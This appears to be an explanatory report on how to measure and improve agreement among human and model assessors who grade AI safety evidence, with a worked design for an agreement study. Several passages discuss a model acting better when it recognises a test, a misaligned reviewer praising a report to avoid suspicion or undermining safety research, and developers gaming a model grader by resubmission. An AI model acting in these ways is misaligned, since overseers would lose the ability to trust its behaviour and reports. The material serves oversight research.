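Models may be more useful for finding doubts than for giving grades. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest defeaters (reasons for doubt) for a safety case. Three reviewers judged 171 of its suggestions. About 52% stated concretely what the problem was, where it was and why it mattered, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

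One useful suggestion about a car's cruise control was that the safety case did not account for incorrect sensor inputs, whereas a suggestion that it might have missed some unspecified factor would be useless.

Eight practitioners also tried the tool while working on safety cases, and added about 32% of its suggestions to the cases. About 23% of the defeaters in this trial came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If both figures are shares of the same total, people and the model both found the remaining 47% or so. Viger argues that a false suggestion does limited harm, because it creates unnecessary doubt rather than false confidence. This is reasonable if reviewers have time to check the suggestions and don't treat the list as complete.

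However, such tools can make agreement between reviewers misleading. Suppose a safety case has 50 flaws, all equally easy to find, and two reviewers each independently find 10. Typically, two of those flaws would be the same, so the reviewers would find 18 between them. Capture–recapture would then correctly estimate the total as 10 × 10 / 2 = 50.

Now suppose a model first gives both reviewers the same 25 of the 50 real flaws. Each reviewer then adds five of the other 25, and they have one of these additions in common. Each reviewer now has 30 flaws, 26 of them shared, and together they have found 34. The review is much better, but capture–recapture now estimates the total at 30 × 30 / 26, or about 35 flaws. This suggests that the reviewers missed only one flaw, when they actually missed 16.

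Reviewers can avoid this by writing their own lists before they see the model's. The practitioners in Viger's study found the tool especially useful as a check after a first pass.

### Claude reviews a report about Claude

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude Mythos 5's review of the report's misalignment section. That section mainly covers Mythos 5 itself and Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic uses internally.

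According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave Claude access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It began by acknowledging the conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
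- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published a less detailed account.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. It published the report anyway, along with the review.

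Claude's review doesn't count as a second risk grade, because Anthropic asked whether the section was faithful to its records, not how high the risk was. But the review covered material that outside assessors may not see. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, had the advantage of independence but worked only from the internal version of the report.

The criticisms are more informative than the praise. An aligned model might honestly call the section faithful, but a misaligned model might do the same to avoid suspicion. If both are equally likely to praise the section, readers can't tell from the praise which kind of model wrote the review. People at Anthropic can check a specific criticism against the company's records whatever the model's motives, but they can't as easily check what the review left out.

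A similar conflict arises when a model helps grade evidence about its successor. In its risk report, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned model might undermine safety research or help future misaligned models. A model that reviews safety evidence could have an opportunity to do both.

Hiring an outside reviewer may not completely remove the model's influence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, the blogger thezvi describes being reassured that a METR red-teamer had found no vulnerabilities as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. During editing, he agreed with a comment from Opus, another Claude model, that this was less reassuring than it seemed. The comment may well have improved his review, and he was still inclined to rate the overall risk "medium", above Anthropic's "low". But if most outside reviewers use the same few models, their judgments will be less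 independent than they appear.

### Five assessors with one blind spot

Suppose five copies of one language model grade 100 dossiers, half of which contain sufficient evidence. In 20 of the insufficient dossiers, the model under test had recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. All five copies miss this problem every time but grade the other 80 dossiers correctly. The table compares them with five assessors who each independently misgrade a random 20% of the dossiers.

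| | Shared blind spot | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each assessor | 80% | 80% |
| Exact agreement between two assessors | 100% | 68% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy of the majority grade | 80% | 94% |

If five independent assessors are each right on 80% of dossiers, any two of them agree on 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their majority vote is wrong on only about 6%, since at least three of them must make a mistake on the same dossier. Five copies of one language model with the same 80% accuracy agree perfectly, but they all make the same errors, so a majority vote can't correct any of them. A developer who chose between the two panels by kappa alone would therefore pick the less accurate one.

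Real assessors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. For numerical grades, suppose the errors of any two assessors have a correlation of *r*. Averaging *k* assessors then reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number of assessors = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If *r* is 0.5, five assessors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and 50 are equivalent to 1.96. Adding more copies could never raise the number above two.

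Using models from different companies should reduce *r*, but not necessarily to zero, because assessors can disagree about grades and still miss the same kinds of problems. The four models in Yu and colleagues' study agreed on grades only as often as chance would predict, yet all of them sometimes missed duplicate labels and unsupported claims.

### When to use model assessors

The best argument for using models as assessors is that they make it affordable to repeat an assessment. Yu and colleagues note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so few organisations will pay several people to review one independently. Models can also search far more material than people can. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged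 for signs of internet access.

That search found all four break-ins Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is some evidence that it works, but a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). An earlier, faster search had missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four.

Models are particularly useful for testing a rubric before people use it. A developer that runs three models 20 times each on 30 dossiers gets 1,800 grades for every criterion. If one model's grades vary between runs, or different models consistently give different grades, the wording may be ambiguous. The developer can then rewrite the criterion and retest it with models that have no memory of the old version, which human graders would find hard to forget. Researchers could also change a single fact in a dossier to see whether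 the grade changes.

The best argument against using models to grade is that agreement between them is so easy to produce that people may mistake it for evidence that the grades are right. A developer that keeps rewriting a rubric until models agree may end up with criteria that models apply consistently but that miss what matters. A widely used model's blind spots would also affect grading at every company that relied on it, while one person's affect only the dossiers that person reads.

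Developers could also submit a weak dossier repeatedly and publish only a passing result. If the dossier has a 10% chance of passing on each run, ten submissions give a 65% chance of at least one pass. A developer with access to the grading model could keep rewriting the dossier until it passed reliably, without collecting any new evidence.

These objections matter much less for testing rubrics than for release decisions, because a mistake in testing a rubric usually leads to another round of editing. A developer that wants a second opinion before releasing a system should still get it from a person who grades the evidence before seeing any model's answer.

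## How should an agreement study on AI safety evidence be run?

An evaluator or regulator could run a useful study with ten assessors and 40 short packages of evidence. If each package took two hours to grade and every assessor regraded eight of them later, the grading would take 960 hours, or about six months of one person's full-time work. The outside review of the Gemini safety case took four person-months for a single document. The study would have eight steps:

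1. Fix the claims and the decision they serve.
2. Build evidence packages that differ in real strength.
3. Write the rubric.
4. Run a calibration exercise on separate packages.
5. Have every assessor grade every package alone.
6. Analyse the grades according to a plan written beforehand.
7. Revise whatever caused the disagreement.
8. Repeat the study on fresh packages.

### Fix the claim and the decision

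The claim must be unambiguous. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Evidence may be sufficient for deployment to a few research teams but not to a whole company.

Each evidence package should state the model version, its tools and safeguards, who will use it, how long the claim is meant to hold, and how much harm or failure the claim allows. It should also name the decision the evidence will inform, such as whether a hospital should let its record-keeping agent delete duplicate records without asking anyone.

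The decision also determines which assessors to study. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018) recommends settling beforehand whether the results should apply to particular people or a wider population. A regulator that always uses the same four reviewers should study those four, but one that might hire any qualified reviewer needs a sample of reviewers from many organisations.

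### Build the packages

Assessors should grade single claims, each presented with its evidence in perhaps 15 pages. This is more practical than grading full risk reports, which are few and take too long to grade. There are more claims to choose from, since METR graded 36 in its three fullest reviews alone.

Claims from the same report aren't fully independent, because they share a developer, a model and often the same tests. Gerke and colleagues describe a student who had collected readings on 2,625 stained spots before asking for statistical help. The spots came from only five blood vessels in three patients, and the planned analysis did not work on such closely related data. A standard correction shows how much information is lost when *n* claims come in groups of *m* per report and results within a report have a correlation of *r*:

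effective number of claims = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If *r* is 0.2, 40 claims from four reports give about as much information as 14 independent claims, while 40 claims from 20 reports give about as much as 33. The organisers should therefore take a few claims from each of many reports. They can create more evidence packages by shortening older reports, altering real ones with the developer's permission, and writing some from scratch.

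*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) offers a good model from medicine. It describes sets of biopsy slides built to test how well pathologists agree. The researchers sampled cases at random within groups defined by original diagnosis, patient age and breast density, and included extra cases of two diagnoses that pathologists often get wrong. Three experts classified each case separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers then divided 240 cases at random into four sets of 60, balanced for diagnosis and difficulty.

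For AI, the organisers could aim for ten evidence packages at each of four grades, with several close to a boundary. This mix has more hard cases than assessors would normally see, so the results need adjusting. Suppose assessors agree on 90% of clear packages and 50% of borderline ones. If half the study's packages are borderline, overall agreement is 70%. If a fifth of real submissions are borderline, expected agreement in practice is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

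### Plant some flaws

To check accuracy as well as agreement, the organisers should put a serious flaw into about 12 of the 40 packages. In a similar experiment described in *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical articles and sent the articles to reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each article, and on average they found only about three of the nine errors. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

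Suppose a package has one fatal flaw, each assessor has a one-in-three chance of noticing it, and anyone who misses it passes the package. Two independent assessors would both notice it 1/9 of the time and both miss it 4/9 of the time. They would agree on 56% of such packages, but in four out of five of those cases they would both be wrong, and only someone who knew about the flaw could tell.

*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used five published papers, each altered with permission to break medical reporting guidelines in ten places. The papers were chosen to be old enough that the trainees had probably not read them. Organisers who plant flaws in AI safety packages could vary them by using the seven broad categories of doubt about real safety arguments in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). For example,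 they might delete failed runs from a test log or use results from an earlier version of the model.

Some planted flaws will be trivial or obvious, so organisers should check them before using them. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) planted random one-line bugs in cryptographic hardware designs and kept a bug only if the design still passed its functional tests but failed a security check. Organisers could similarly keep a flaw only if the package still reads normally and three outside experts who are told about the flaw agree that it should lower the grade.

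Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. The planted bugs in the hardware study each changed a single line, but some of the natural flaws were missing protections. Organisers should therefore remove material as well as alter it, for instance by deleting every mention of one kind of attack. They should report detection rates for planted and natural flaws separately.

Assessors who know they are in a study may also examine the evidence more carefully than usual. Oster and colleagues suggest that an ideal study would mix test cases into assessors' ordinary work. A regulator could do this if its reviewers had agreed in advance to receive occasional test packages.

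### Give everyone the same material

All ten assessors should sign the same nondisclosure terms and receive the same files with the same redactions. They should send questions to a coordinator, who passes the developer's answers on to everyone. The organisers should remove the developer's verdict and any earlier reviews, and ask assessors to note separately anything they know about the model from elsewhere.

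Developers will refuse to share some evidence even on these terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that they at least disclose that this evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

The organisers can also measure how much access to confidential material changes the grades. For eight packages, assessors could grade the public version, record the grade, and then grade again with the confidential material. If most grades fall, readers of public reports are probably too generous. If the grades move closer together, some of the earlier disagreement came from assessors guessing differently about what they hadn't seen.

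### Choose assessors who think differently

The organisers should recruit assessors from several professions and teams, including people with different views on AI risk. They might choose four safety engineers, three people who test AI models and three auditors, from at least six organisations.

An agreement study needs several assessors from each school of thought. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations, but with only three, they could not tell how much of a psychiatrist's grading reflected a school of thought and how much was personal. Each assessor should also write a paragraph before grading begins on what they consider convincing evidence, as Jafari and colleagues recommend.

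### Write the rubric, practise, then grade alone

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI coding systems, recommends grading categories specific enough for two experts to apply independently. The rubric's examples should include borderline cases, counterexamples and cases on which experts first disagreed. If the examples show only excellent and terrible evidence, they give assessors little help with the evidence that causes disputes.

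The assessors then practise on about six extra packages. They grade each one alone and then discuss their differences, and the organisers clarify any wording that assessors read differently. The discussion should settle what the rubric means without pressing anyone to change their view of what counts as good evidence. The rubric then stays fixed until the study ends. The grades from before the discussion are worth keeping as a rough measure of agreement without calibration.

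In the main study, each assessor grades the packages in a different random order, without seeing anyone else's grades. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case also began by reading alone, but an agreement study must keep each assessor's first judgments separate. Assessors grade each criterion and the package overall, and record how confident they are and how long they took.

Assessors also list their doubts on a standard form. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes one that records which claim or evidence a doubt affects, why it matters, how severe it is and who raised it. Such forms make it easier to tell whether two assessors gave the same low grade for the same reason.

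About a month later, each assessor regrades eight packages without looking at their earlier grades. The differences between the two sets of grades show how much of the disagreement comes from individual assessors being inconsistent.

### How many packages?

Suppose two assessors agree on 60% of packages, and chance would produce 30% agreement. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43. A common approximation, used in *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, gives the 95% margin of error:

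margin = 1.96 × √[Pₒ(1 − Pₒ)/*n*] / (1 − Pₑ)

With 30 packages, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 30) / 0.70, or about 0.25, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.68. With 100 packages, the margin falls to 0.14, and reducing it to 0.10 takes 189 packages. By the same formula, the unweighted kappa of 0.41 that Huang and colleagues found for security controls has a margin of about 0.26, so their result is consistent with both poor and fairly good agreement.

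An agreement study on AI safety evidence cannot yet measure agreement with high precision. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, calculate that two people using two equally common grades would need to grade 784 items to estimate a kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05. They would need 503 items to show that a kappa of 0.70 is better than 0.60.

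Adding assessors makes the estimate of agreement somewhat more precise, because each package then provides more comparisons. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, consider a two-grade scale on which pairs of assessors agree about 80% of the time. To estimate that figure to within five percentage points, a study needs 144 cases with three assessors but only 95 with eight. On the same assumptions, eight assessors and 40 packages would give a margin of about eight points, which is precise enough to show whether disagreement is a serious problem.

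### How many assessors?

A study needs more assessors if some are much more lenient than others. The table compares two ways to calculate how many packages a study needs if its organisers expect an intraclass correlation of 0.80 and want an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.60. The general formula described by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *ICCDesign* does not account for differences in leniency. Mondal, Cassese and colleagues (2025) do account for them in *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*, and their ranges in the table reflect different statistical methods.

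| Assessors | General formula | Leniency variance is a tenth of the residual variance | Leniency variance is half of the residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 packages | 26–54 | more than 1,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 20–28 | more than 1,000 |
| 10 | 17 | 17–22 | 26–33 |
| 15 | 16 | 16–21 | 18–22 |

If assessors differ greatly in leniency, a five-person study could fail even with 1,000 packages, although the general formula requires only 20. However many packages an assessor grades, they provide only one example of how lenient an assessor can be. Mondal and colleagues advise using at least five assessors. Ten would be safer for AI safety evidence, since nobody yet knows how much leniency varies.

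The study can then show how many assessors to put on a panel for real decisions. If one assessor's grade has a reliability of ρ and the panel's average should reach *R*, the Spearman–Brown formula can be rearranged to give:

*k* = *R*(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − *R*)]

For a ρ of 0.50 and a target of 0.80, this is (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.20), so the panel needs four people. The panel would need six people if the true reliability were 0.40, and three if it were 0.60. A regulator should therefore choose the panel size using the low end of the confidence interval for ρ.

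### Read the pattern of disagreement

Organisers can't tell what to fix from a single agreement figure. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out for AI benchmarks, adding test questions doesn't help if the problem is that the scorers disagree. The table lists the main patterns to look for.

| Pattern in the grades | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor grades nearly everything a level lower | leniency gap | calibrate again with shared examples |
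| Most disputes involve one criterion | unclear wording | rewrite that criterion |
| The same groups split over the same kind of evidence, and do so again when they regrade | stable camps | report both views |
| Assessors often change their own grades | slips or haste | allow more time or use a larger panel |
| Assessors agree but miss planted flaws | shared blind spot | add other expertise or change how they review |

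A table of agreement between every pair of assessors makes it easy to spot when some are more lenient than others. Vanbelle and colleagues use an invented example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. Pairs agree 73% of the time on average, but 88% if one doctor is left out. That doctor called 12 recordings abnormal, while the others each called between six and nine abnormal.

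An assessor who grades more strictly than the others may be too strict, or may be the only one who noticed a real problem. Before training that assessor to grade like the others, the organisers should check how many planted flaws each assessor found. If the strict assessor found more flaws without failing more sound evidence packages, the others need training instead.

A split between camps of assessors can look like a difference in leniency, but it appears only with certain kinds of evidence. Suppose 12 of the 40 packages rely partly on an earlier version's good record, as in the hospital example, and five assessors consistently accept such records while five reject them. The organisers could ask everyone to grade those packages twice more, once counting the record as evidence and once disregarding it. If agreement is high both times, the assessors disagree about whether the record should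 count, and more calibration would only hide that disagreement.

Some patterns will be due to chance. If a rubric has ten equally clear criteria, one will still come out worst. The organisers should test any rewritten criterion on fresh packages, because the assessors will remember the old ones. They could build 80 packages at the start and divide them at random into two matched sets, as Oster and colleagues did with their slides. Even then, if one pair's agreement rose from 60% to 75% between two sets of 40, the margin of error on that change would be about 20 points, so the organisers should judge improvement across all the pairs.

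### Publish the study so that others can check it

The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, list 15 things that researchers should report. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) includes how the researchers chose the items, the assessors and the sample size, what information the assessors had, whether the assessors worked independently, and how uncertain the results are. It also suggests publishing detailed results, which in a study of AI safety evidence would mean every grade, without names.

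Oster and colleagues would also have researchers describe where the cases came from and how they established the correct answers. A study of AI safety evidence should also report the exact model versions, each assessor's ties to the developers, and any use of language models in grading.

The checklist is most useful during planning. A badly designed study can satisfy every item, because researchers only have to state whether assessors worked independently, not ensure that they did. Gerke and colleagues recommend settling the statistical plan before collecting data. Otherwise, researchers could calculate several versions of kappa and publish only the highest.

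### Report the spread to the decision-maker

When a panel grades a real submission, a single combined grade can hide a serious flaw that only one or two assessors noticed. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw and each of four assessors independently has a one-in-three chance of noticing it, roughly the detection rate for errors in the *BMJ* experiment. At least one assessor will notice it 80% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁴), but three or more will notice it only 11% of the time. A majority verdict would therefore usually pass the safety case, even though a list of every assessor's objections would usually include the flaw.

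For the hospital's agent, a useful report might read as follows:

> Two assessors graded the evidence moderate and two graded it weak. They disagreed about whether the previous version's record should count. All four would grade the evidence moderate if the hospital accepts that record, and weak if it doesn't. One assessor also noticed that no test involved two patients with the same name. The developer has confirmed this and has not yet run such a test.

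The hospital's managers would learn none of this from an average of "between weak and moderate". With the full report, they can decide whether the old record should count, which depends partly on how much risk they will accept, and they can ask for the missing test.

The report should also include the panel's track record. If similar panels missed a third of planted flaws, the hospital should be cautious even about a unanimous "strong". *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) treats the reliability of the average as the right measure when people use averaged ratings. If the report gives an average grade, it should therefore give the reliability of that average along with the reliability of a single assessor.

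The developer should have to answer every objection that an assessor grades as serious, and someone outside the developer should check the answer. A lone objection shouldn't automatically block a release, because a large enough panel will nearly always include someone who objects to something. The hospital should adopt this rule before it sees any grades, so that it can't dismiss an objection just because the release is urgent.
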